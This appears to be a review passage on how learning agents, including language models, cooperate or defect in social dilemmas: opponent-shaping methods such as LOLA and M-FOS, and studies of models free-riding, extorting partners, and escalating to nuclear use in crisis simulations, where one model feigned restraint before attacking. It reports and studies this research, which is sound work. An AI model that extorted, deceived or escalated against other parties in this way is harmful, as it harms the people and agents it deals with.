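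Leibo and colleagues attribute the effect of network size to differences in how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone, so a larger network helps agents learn aggression in the apple game and cooperation in the hunting game. This is a reason to doubt any general claim that more capable agents will cooperate either more or less than weaker ones. The payoff tables can't show this difference between the games, because both can produce a prisoner's dilemma.

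*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses a version of Gathering in which the conflict is harder to avoid. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so even an agent that never fires can harm the group by picking too many.

Recent work still treats defection as the normal result of independent training in social dilemmas. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) write in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that such training often leads to mutual defection unless someone modifies the rewards or incentives. In their method, agents tell each other their rewards and adjust them by the difference. In the running prisoner's dilemma, this swaps the lone defector's reward of 3 with the lone cooperator's 0. Cooperating then earns a reward 2 higher than defecting whatever the other player does, so the same gradient learning that led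 to defection leads to cooperation. But the agents have to report their rewards honestly and train on the adjusted ones, and an owner who wants the 3 has no reason to allow that.

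## Training methods that take the other agents' learning into account

A self-interested agent can still learn to cooperate if its training accounts for the other agent's learning. How one agent plays now affects what the other gets rewarded for, and therefore how the other will play after its next update. Researchers call using this influence "opponent shaping", where "opponent" means any other agent, even one inclined to cooperate.

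### Looking one update ahead

Independent training changes Row's parameters $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, with Column's parameters held fixed. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an algorithm, LOLA, that instead raises the payoff Row will get after Column has taken one training step:

$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \quad \text{where} \quad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

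Here $\eta$ is the size of Column's step. If the step is small, this payoff is roughly $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + (\Delta\theta_2)^T \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1$, which is what Row gets now plus the effect on Row of Column's change. Column's step depends on how Row plays, so Row can differentiate through it. Row's update then follows

$$\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\, (\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^T\, \nabla_{\theta_1} \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

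The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second, the shaping term, is the product of how much Row gains when Column's parameters change and how much a change in Row's behaviour would redirect Column's learning. The latter factor is a cross-derivative of Column's payoff.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the shaping term is zero. Column's payoff is $1 + 2p - q$, so its gradient with respect to $q$ is always −1, and Row cannot change it by changing $p$. Two LOLA agents would therefore learn to defect, just as independent learners do.

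This changes if the players repeat the game and Row remembers the last round. Suppose that Row cooperates with probability $a$ after Column cooperates and $b$ after Column defects, while Column cooperates with a fixed probability $q$. Row then cooperates in a share $b + (a-b)q$ of rounds, and the long-run average payoffs are

$$V_1 = 1 - b + (2 - a + b)\,q, \qquad V_2 = 1 + 2b + (2(a - b) - 1)\,q$$

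Column's gradient for $q$ is now $2(a-b) - 1$, which Row can make positive by raising $a$ more than 1/2 above $b$. The cross-derivative is 2 for $a$ and −2 for $b$. If all three probabilities start at 1/2, an independent learner has a gradient of −0.5 for both $a$ and $b$, so it lowers them equally. With $\eta = 1/4$, the shaping term adds 1 to the gradient for $a$ and subtracts 1 from the gradient for $b$. Row becomes more likely to cooperate in response to cooperation and less likely to cooperate in response to defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

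Foerster and colleagues found much the same in experiments with agents that remember one round. Their payoffs were 3 lower than those in the running example, so the scores given here are theirs plus 3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94 per round and played tit-for-tat about 81% of the time, while pairs of independent learners averaged 1.02. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent scored 1.72 against an independent learner, which scored 1.46. An agent therefore scored higher with LOLA than with independent learning, whichever method the other agent used.

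"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also tests its method in the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin but loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. Independent learners took coins of either colour, while LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time.

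### What LOLA assumes about the other agent

To calculate the shaping term, Row needs Column's parameters, reward function and learning rule. Agents with separate owners would rarely have all of these. When the LOLA agents in the Coin Game had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. The derivatives are also noisy and take a lot of computation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, note that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large models.

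LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an independent learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. Each agent then expects the other to adapt to it, but doesn't account for the other's attempts to shape its own learning. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant".

This can go wrong in Chicken, and it does so even in the one-shot game because the cross-derivative is not zero. If Row dares with probability $s$ and Column with probability $r$, Row's LOLA gradient for daring is $1 - 3r + \eta(12 + 9s)$. The shaping term, $\eta(12 + 9s)$, is always positive because daring more teaches the other driver to yield. With $\eta = 0.1$, two LOLA drivers who start equally likely to dare become more likely to dare at every step, until they always crash. In a repeated version where a crash costs each driver 100, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that two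 LOLA agents averaged −86, while two independent learners averaged about 0.

LOLA can move agents away from stable points where ordinary learning would have stayed. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes this partly to a missing term in the derivative. Foerster and colleagues dropped this term, which lets Row adapt to where Column is heading. The paper proposes keeping the term and blending LOLA with a more stable rule, under which agents adapt to each other's learning without trying to shape it. *LOQA* (2024) describes COLA as an attempt to remove the inconsistency between what each agent assumes about the other and what the other actually does.

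### Learning over many updates

LOLA accounts for only a step or so of the other agent's learning. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the whole of the other agent's training as one long game. In each turn, the M-FOS agent picks a complete policy and plays one episode with it, and then the other agent updates. The M-FOS agent's score is its total reward over all the episodes (100 in the small games). It learns to pick policies by trial and error, so it doesn't need derivatives of the other agent's update or access to that agent's reward or learning rule. In the small games, however, it did have access to the other agent's current policy.

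Lu and colleagues had each method train against the others in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each cell below gives the average payoff of the method on the left, with 3 added back as before:

| | Against an independent learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | 1.02 | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| LOLA | 1.70 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | 2.49 | 2.27 | 1.99 |

The independent learner earns less against M-FOS than the payoff of 1 it could have secured by always defecting. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then keeps switching between an extortion-like policy and defection. The learner updates in small gradient steps, so it adapts too slowly to keep up. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with a learner that could see M-FOS's next policy and best-respond to it, M-FOS still earned 2.29, using a policy close to the extortion strategies described earlier.

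Foerster and colleagues found no gain from trying to exploit LOLA with a more elaborate gradient method, but warned that a wider search might succeed. Such a search later succeeded, but only with the version of M-FOS trained with a genetic algorithm. The version trained with policy gradients ended up cooperating with LOLA, and each earned about 1.98.

The bottom row of the table, for M-FOS, combines results from agents trained in different ways. It has the highest payoff in every column, but two owners who both choose M-FOS for that reason may not get the nearly full cooperation it shows. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) distinguishes training against independent learners, which commonly produces exploitation, from training against another M-FOS agent, which produces reciprocity. Two M-FOS agents that train together are themselves independent learners at the meta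 level, so their final behavior depends heavily on how they are initialized. Lu and colleagues got around this by pairing the agents with independent learners at first and gradually switching to M-FOS partners, a schedule that separate owners would have to agree on.

### Advantage Alignment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to shape what the other agent learns without simulating its updates. The method assumes that each agent learns to maximise its own return and chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the return it expects from the action. So if Row's behaviour raises the return Column expects from an action, Column will take that action more often.

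The resulting rule changes one number in an ordinary policy-gradient update, the advantage $A_i$. An advantage measures how much better things turned out for agent $i$ in a given round than it could have expected on average. Row replaces its own advantage at time $t$ with

$$A^*_t = A_{1,t} + \beta\gamma \left( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_{1,k} \right) A_{2,t}$$

The first term reinforces actions that are good for Row, as usual. The sum in brackets measures how well Row has done so far, weighting recent rounds more heavily, and $A_{2,t}$ measures how good the current actions are for Column. Their product reinforces actions that help Column if Row has done well, and actions that hurt Column if Row has done badly. The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight this effect gets relative to Row's immediate interest.

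One example is the second round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two untrained agents that choose at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 2$. When Row cooperates, the average advantage is −0.5 for Row and +1 for Column.

| First round (Row, Column) | Row's advantage in that round | Row's new advantage from cooperating in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +0.5 | +0.31 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | −1.5 | −2.93 |
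| Row defects, Column cooperates | +1.5 | +1.93 |
| Both defect | −0.5 | −1.31 |

Training reinforces cooperation exactly when Column cooperated in the first round, so the reinforced policy is tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues trained agents on 16-round games, and the learned policies, averaged over ten runs, closely resembled tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, their agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors couldn't exploit them.

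Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so the rule, unlike LOLA, doesn't push agents away from one. But permanent defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the rule doesn't help agents that already defect permanently, and its success depends on where the agents start.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the rule can be extended to more than two agents by adding one such product for each of the others. The rule also makes shaping computationally practical for language models, and Piche and colleagues apply it to them. It still requires the other agents' advantages, and therefore information about their rewards, during training but not afterward.

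### Why two shapers cooperate

In each of these experiments, agents that try to shape each other's learning for their own benefit often end up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains why in three steps, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

An agent that takes its partner's learning into account will extort one that doesn't. An independent learner follows the gradient of its own reward, so a partner that rewards its cooperation just enough can lead it to cooperate on unfair terms. In experiments, the learning-aware agent learned to do this even when it started out always defecting.

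Second, extorters who meet push each other towards cooperation. Two players who both use the extortion strategy from the section on repeated play end up with an average payoff of 1 each. If Row starts to forgive one defection in ten, Row's average rises to 1.14 and Column's to 1.27. Column's strategy ensures that it gains twice as much as Row, but Row still does better than before, so Row's training favours the change. Column's training favours a similar change for the same reason. When Meulemans and colleagues let two agents that had learned extortion train against each other, both became cooperative.

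Third, a population needs both independent learners and shapers for its agents to learn to cooperate. Independent learners give an agent a reason to switch from permanent defection to extortion, and other shapers give it a reason to switch from extortion to cooperation. Agents in mixed groups learned to cooperate, but groups made up only of shapers stayed at mutual defection, because the shapers saw no one learning within the period they could observe. This held across 32 training runs.

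The same account explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates an independent learner that starts from the other agent's current parameters. After a few simulated updates, this learner still resembles another shaper, so both pressures are present, but after many it becomes an ordinary learner that the LOLA agent can extort. In the experiments, LOLA pairs that looked only a few updates ahead cooperated, while pairs that looked far ahead scored badly. A policy from a pair that looked 20 updates ahead extorted a new independent learner, which suggests that the pair had been trying to extort each other.

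Meulemans and colleagues also trained recurrent neural networks whose memory spans many episodes. A learner usually averages over a batch of games before it updates, so an action in one game can affect later episodes in every game in the batch, and a shaper should include all of these effects when it credits the action. With this correction, the networks extorted independent learners and cooperated with each other without being told which kind of partner they faced. The same networks ended up defecting when they were trained with M-FOS's update rule.

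They repeated the experiment in a small grid world where apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and where agents can temporarily freeze each other. Against an independent learner, the shaper left most of the cleaning to its partner, but the partner still earned more than it did against agents trained by other methods. Two shapers paired together divided the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often.

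### Cooperation from a variety of partners

In their experiments, Meulemans and colleagues designated some agents as independent learners, which updated quickly, and others as shapers, which updated slowly. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that one kind of agent can fill both roles. Networks with memory learn quickly within a game because they can infer from the history so far who they are playing and adapt without any change to their parameters. They also learn slowly across games through ordinary training.

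Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with 1 subtracted from each of the running payoffs. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies that depended only on the previous round. Each fixed strategy was defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. Two training methods were tested, each with ten random seeds. One was standard policy gradient. The other trained a network to predict the course of the game, including rewards, and then favoured actions with better predicted results over the next 15 rounds.

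With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They stopped doing so when Weis and colleagues made either of two changes:

- Without the fixed strategies, so that each agent played only another learner, both agents ended up defecting. For the predictive method, this version also removed those strategies from the games used for pretraining.
- When the agents were told at the start whether they faced a learner, and which fixed strategy they faced if not, they also ended up defecting.

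The second result shows that cooperation here depends on the agents' uncertainty about each other as well as on variety. An agent that knows its opponent's strategy from the start doesn't need to adapt during the game, and if it doesn't adapt, other agents can't shape it. Having AI agents identify themselves, as some have proposed, may therefore make this kind of cooperation harder, although it could support cooperation in other ways.

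Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by training agents in stages. They first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good reply to each within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, and earned about 1.9 per round with the predictive method and 2.25 with the policy-gradient method, after adding 1 back to the scores. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. With the predictive method, both moved to cooperation. With the policy-gradient method, they moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later fell back into mutual defection.

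No agent in this experiment modeled its opponent's learning rule or had a shaping term in its update, so the shaping came from ordinary training on each agent's own reward. Weis and colleagues see this as encouraging for large models, which already adapt to their context and train on varied data. The evidence comes from small networks playing one two-player game, and real agents may meet partners quite unlike strategies drawn at random. Every game also had exactly 100 rounds, so players who reasoned back from the last round would defect throughout. Weis and colleagues consider this long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end, but more capable agents might learn to exploit the last rounds.

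### Shaping as exploitation

In Meulemans and colleagues' account, extortion is a stage on the way to cooperation, but agents leave that stage only if their partners resist. A shaper that meets only independent learners has no reason to stop extorting them. In the Coin Game, Lu and colleagues' M-FOS agent averaged 44 points against an independent learner, which averaged −25. When two M-FOS agents played each other, each averaged about 21.

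*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents built on language models can use shaping to exploit their opponents or to benefit both sides. Its method, ShapeLLM, is a version of M-FOS that needs only the interaction between the agents. Its shapers steered learning opponents towards results that favoured the shaper in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in chicken and in matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt and in a modified prisoner's dilemma, shaping led both agents to better results. This fits the games' payoffs, since a shaper's best result in the stag hunt is the equilibrium its partner also prefers, whereas in chicken it does best when its partner always yields. An owner who lets an agent keep learning from its dealings with others therefore risks another agent steering that learning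 to the owner's disadvantage.

### Changing what the agent maximises

All these methods keep the agent's own payoff as its objective but account for more of the effects of its behaviour. Other methods change the objective. Inequity aversion, for example, subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when the agents' rewards differ. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda$ for each point by which an agent is ahead and $\mu$ for each point by which it is behind. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lone defector's 3 becomes $3 - 3\lambda$ and the lone cooperator's 0 becomes $-3\mu$. If $\lambda$ is above 1/3, cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator. But defecting is still the best reply to a defector, so the game becomes something like a stag hunt, and the agents may still end up defecting. Altmann and colleagues found that inequity aversion needed careful tuning and failed to produce cooperation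 in either version of the game they tried.

Agents can also reward each other for cooperating. When Row cooperates, Row's payoff falls by 1 and Column's rises by 2, so if Column transfers 1.5 to Row in return, both gain 0.5. Altmann and colleagues describe two such methods. In LIO, each agent learns what rewards to give others for their actions, and in MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. Both are sensitive to the scale of the payoffs. LIO stopped producing cooperation when the payoffs were rescaled. MATE's tokens must be worth at least 1 with the payoffs in the running example, and at least 10 if those payoffs are multiplied by ten.

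In each case the agent still maximises a single number, but that number is no longer its own payoff in the original game. If Column actually hands over the 1.5, the game has new payoffs and Row maximises its own. But if the penalty for inequality exists only in training, the agent gives up payoffs that its owner would have wanted.

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, a method from Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent uses what it has learned. The agent learns $Q_1(a_1, a_2)$, the return it expects from each joint action, from its own rewards only. It also learns to predict the other agent's reply $c(a_1)$ to each of its actions. It then chooses actions by

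$$Q_1(a_1, a_2) + \alpha\, Q_1(c(a_1), a_1)$$

The second term estimates Column's payoff as what Row would get in Column's place. This requires the two players' situations to be similar, but they need not be identical. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, if the agent predicts the same reply to both actions, cooperating lowers the first term by 1 and raises the second by $2\alpha$, so the agent cooperates if $\alpha$ is above 1/2. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent roughly maximises welfare, even though the players don't share rewards.

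An agent that does only this is easy to exploit. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it averaged 0.7 against an independent learner that averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore train a second, hostile policy by subtracting the extra term instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse off the other agent's actions leave it than cooperation would. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again.

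Paired with a learner of the same kind, this switching agent achieved a combined payoff of 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two independent learners. In the river-cleaning game, the purely cooperative version earned a combined reward of 18 and the switching version 16, but the results varied too much between runs to show that either was better. Morri and colleagues tested only two-player games, where it is clear whom to punish.

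This gets the switching agent's owner about 3 per round in the prisoner's dilemma instead of 1. But the agent isn't maximising its owner's payoff, because a payoff-maximising agent would try to extort more from the same learner.

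## Language-model agents in social dilemmas

Most of the agents described so far started with random parameters and learned all their habits in training. A language model already has habits when it starts playing, because much of the human text it learned from is about people who share, bargain and keep promises, and because its developers trained it to be helpful. It may therefore cooperate where a small network would learn to defect. Experiments since 2025 have tested how well this tendency to cooperate holds up, both in models as released and in models trained further on their own payoffs.

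### Reasoning and free-riding

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, gave four pairs of models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to a partner, who receives double. The payoffs are those of the running example multiplied by 100. The prompt doesn't name the game or state a goal, and it describes future interaction as uncertain. The models also played a four-player public goods game. Each player keeps 100 points or puts them into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes loses 50 points on net and gives each of the others 50.

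One version in each pair answers directly, while the other reasons at length first. The table shows how many times out of 100 each version cooperated.

| Models (direct / reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, direct | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, direct | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
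| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek V3 already defected most of the time without reasoning, and Claude still mostly cooperated when it reasoned. The two versions in a pair may also have been trained differently in other ways. Li and Shirado avoided that problem by using only GPT-4o and telling it to write out a set number of reasoning steps in the public goods game. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with no extra steps to 33% with fifteen, and most of the drop came within the first five or six. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

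Defecting is the dominant action in both games for a player who wants points, so these models may not have been making a mistake. The prompt didn't specify a goal, so the model had to guess one. In one trial, the last step GPT-4o listed was to secure its own interest, which its instructions didn't include. A low rate of cooperation in a one-shot game may therefore reflect the goal a model assumes rather than poor judgement about the game. The newer models in the CoopEval benchmark all defected in one-shot games too.

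Free-riding is more worrying in repeated games, where even a self-interested player has a reason to cooperate. Li and Shirado had groups of four play a ten-round public goods game, with 100 groups for each mix of GPT-4o and o1. The agents weren't told when the game would end. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. Their rates moved closer together, but the group's overall rate ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

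In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, the agents chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Each agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and contributions grew by a factor of 1.6 before the group shared them. With all seven in the same group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 to its contributor, so an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 instead of contributing them. Punishment might be expected to deter this. It costs one token and takes three from the target, so the other six could wipe out the gain by spending one token each.

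The four models that don't reason at length almost never free-rode (contributed five tokens or fewer). Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people averaged in the experiment the game is based on. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini free-rode 69% of the time, o1-preview 51%, and o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting 30%. But o3-mini never free-rode at its medium setting, where it contributed 11.1 tokens on average, so the results don't show that more reasoning always produces more free-riding. The figures for o1-preview and the highest o3-mini setting come from a single run each, and the others from five.

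The models also made little use of punishment. People in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, but no model punished more often than it rewarded. When o1-mini chose the group without sanctions, it explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues again stated no goal in the prompt, but they tested two of the models with different game parameters and with a prompt written as a story, and found largely the same behaviour.

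### Cooperation that ignores the payoffs

A model that contributes may be responding to the payoffs or just doing what seems fair. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations with a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round for ten rounds. If contributions total at least 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability $p$.

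If every player contributes an equal share of the target, which is 20, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player expects $40(1-p)$. A group that cares about expected payoffs should therefore meet the target when $p$ is above one half and contribute nothing when it is below. When $p = 0$, there is no risk of loss, so any contribution is wasted.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games, ten per condition, with five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). When copies of one model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk level above zero, and Grok 4.20 contributed far more. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

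Four of the five models also contributed at zero risk, when neither caution nor concern for others could justify it. The original prompt may have encouraged this by calling the pool a "climate account", saying that the group "must" reach the target, and describing the game as a social dilemma. Two revised prompts tested this. One replaced those phrases with neutral ones, and the other also told the player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution out of 40.

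| Prompt | Risk | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| Neutral | 0 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| Neutral, own payoff as goal | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| Neutral, own payoff as goal | 10% | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| Neutral, own payoff as goal | 90% | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

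The moral wording had little effect, but stating a goal had a large effect on three of the models. Experiments whose prompts omit the goal, including those on reasoning, are therefore harder to interpret. Even with a stated goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded to the risk, contributing little when it was low and the full share when it was high. Claude and Gemini contributed the equal share even at a risk of 10%, where the expected payoff is 36 each if nobody contributes and 20 if everyone contributes equally.

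Arithmetic errors don't fully explain the models' choices. Using the original prompt, Huynh and colleagues separately asked the models whether contributing or keeping everything had the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but kept contributing the same amount. A very cautious player might contribute the same amount at any positive risk, but not at zero risk. You therefore can't tell how a model will play by asking it which action is best.

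The models adjusted only partly to their partners. With five scripted partners who never contribute, one player's 40 units can't reach the target, so the best reply is to contribute nothing. Claude contributed about 8 units and Qwen about 30. A model that doesn't know its partners are scripted might sensibly contribute for a few rounds to see what they do, but Qwen contributed 12 of its 30 units after the target was out of reach. Across 1,000 games with various scripted partners, the models played the best reply in 186, and in all 186 that reply was the equal share.

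A habit of contributing exactly the equal share can also fail when models mix, and testing a model only with copies of itself would not reveal this. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. But Qwen usually contributes nothing in the last round, and when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

These models are among the newest in any of these experiments, but the results may not carry over to the strongest reasoning models. Huynh and colleagues chose one model per company that could plausibly be used to run many agents at scale, and they ran Qwen and Grok without extended reasoning. Much of the evidence on free-riding comes from GPT-4o and o1, which date from 2024, so we can infer little from their specific rates about what a current model would do.

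### Longer records of past play

Players in a repeated game need some memory to reward cooperation and punish defection. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) find that language models often cooperate less when they can see more of the past. They had copies of seven open models play the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game, in which a player risks points by relying on the other's goodwill. After each round the game continued with probability 0.99, up to 500 rounds. They prompted the agents to aim for long-term total reward and to reason before choosing. The agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds, with three runs for each setting.

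Most models rarely cooperated in most games when they could see no previous rounds. Seeing one or two rounds often raised cooperation sharply, which is consistent with the theory of reciprocity. But seeing more rounds lowered it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see eighty. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

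The models looked unusually cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven cooperated almost every time, however much history they saw beyond the first round. In the public goods game, the cooperation rate of one of those five, GPT-OSS-120B, fell from 75% to 4% as its history grew from two rounds to eighty. The prisoner's dilemma is probably the most discussed game in the models' training text, so some of them may be recalling advice on how to play it. The games also differ in their payoffs and number of players, so this comparison can't show that memorisation is the cause. Still, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma alone is weak evidence of a general ability to sustain cooperation.

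To test whether long prompts were the problem, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced all except the two most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. The content of the history therefore matters more than its length. The models choose with some randomness, so one will occasionally defect by chance, and with a long history that defection stays visible for many rounds. Grim trigger is fragile for the same reason, although these models don't follow such a strict rule. When an agent that could see two rounds played one that could see 80, the one with the longer history cooperated less.

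Reasoning often made this worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered directly but cooperated only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. This is the most extreme case, because Liu and colleagues selected the game with the largest effect for each model. The result still agrees with the GPT-4o experiment, and this time the prompt stated a goal that favours cooperation.

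A small model, Mistral 7B, was also trained on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not trained on. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. Agents that always cooperate with copies of themselves may also be easy to exploit.

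### Crises with a deadline

Models behaved far more aggressively in the crisis simulations in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both announced an intention and then chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. Each pair of different models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

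Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight actions that involved some concession. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when the game had a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak on Payne's escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. On that scale, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times because a rule simulating accidents raised the lower level it had chosen, whereas Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

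The effect of the deadline fits the theory of games with a known last round, after which no player can retaliate. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which Gemini failed to predict. But the deadlines came with different stories, which may explain part of the change.

These games are also a poor guide to how models behave when both sides can do well. Every game had a winner and a loser, so a model playing to win had little reason to settle for an outcome good for both. Stories about nuclear crises tend to be about escalation, and the models may partly have been following that pattern. With only 21 games, the differences between models are uncertain.

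### Training on the agent's own payoff

Apart from the test with Mistral 7B, all of these experiments used models as released. Piche and colleagues trained models further, rewarding each agent with its own payoff from the game, and looked at whether cooperation survived. They used three games of ten rounds each:

- A repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- Split No-Comm, where two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each agent values an item at 1 or 10, and both can see all the values.
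- Trust-and-Split, where two agents divide ten coins. Each gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The agent whose hand wins values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Both send a message, and then each asks for a number of coins. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

In the two dividing games, each agent gets what it requests if the requests don't exceed the supply. Otherwise, the agents share the supply in proportion to their requests. If both request all ten coins in Trust-and-Split, each gets five, which are worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other. Each agent has the winning hand half the time, so each averages 27.5 per round. If they instead tell the truth and give all the coins to the agent that values them more, each averages 50.

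Piche and colleagues used GRPO to train open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with four to eight billion parameters. GRPO runs a batch of games from the same starting conditions and reinforces the choices made in games that went better than the others. Each agent plays against a copy of itself and is an independent learner in the sense used in the earlier sections.

All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model at first earned more than mutual defection would give, then gradually fell to that level. In the dividing games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma started badly and became greedy without first learning to cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

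The prompt called the actions A and B and didn't mention the prisoner's dilemma. The models might still have recognised the game, since many studies use the same payoffs, but memorised advice to cooperate would make the drift away from cooperation harder to explain. A larger uncertainty is how closely the experiments resemble ordinary development. These were small models trained on one game at a time, and a developer would more likely train on a mixture of tasks. The experiments don't show how much of that mixture would have to reward greedy play before the models stopped cooperating.

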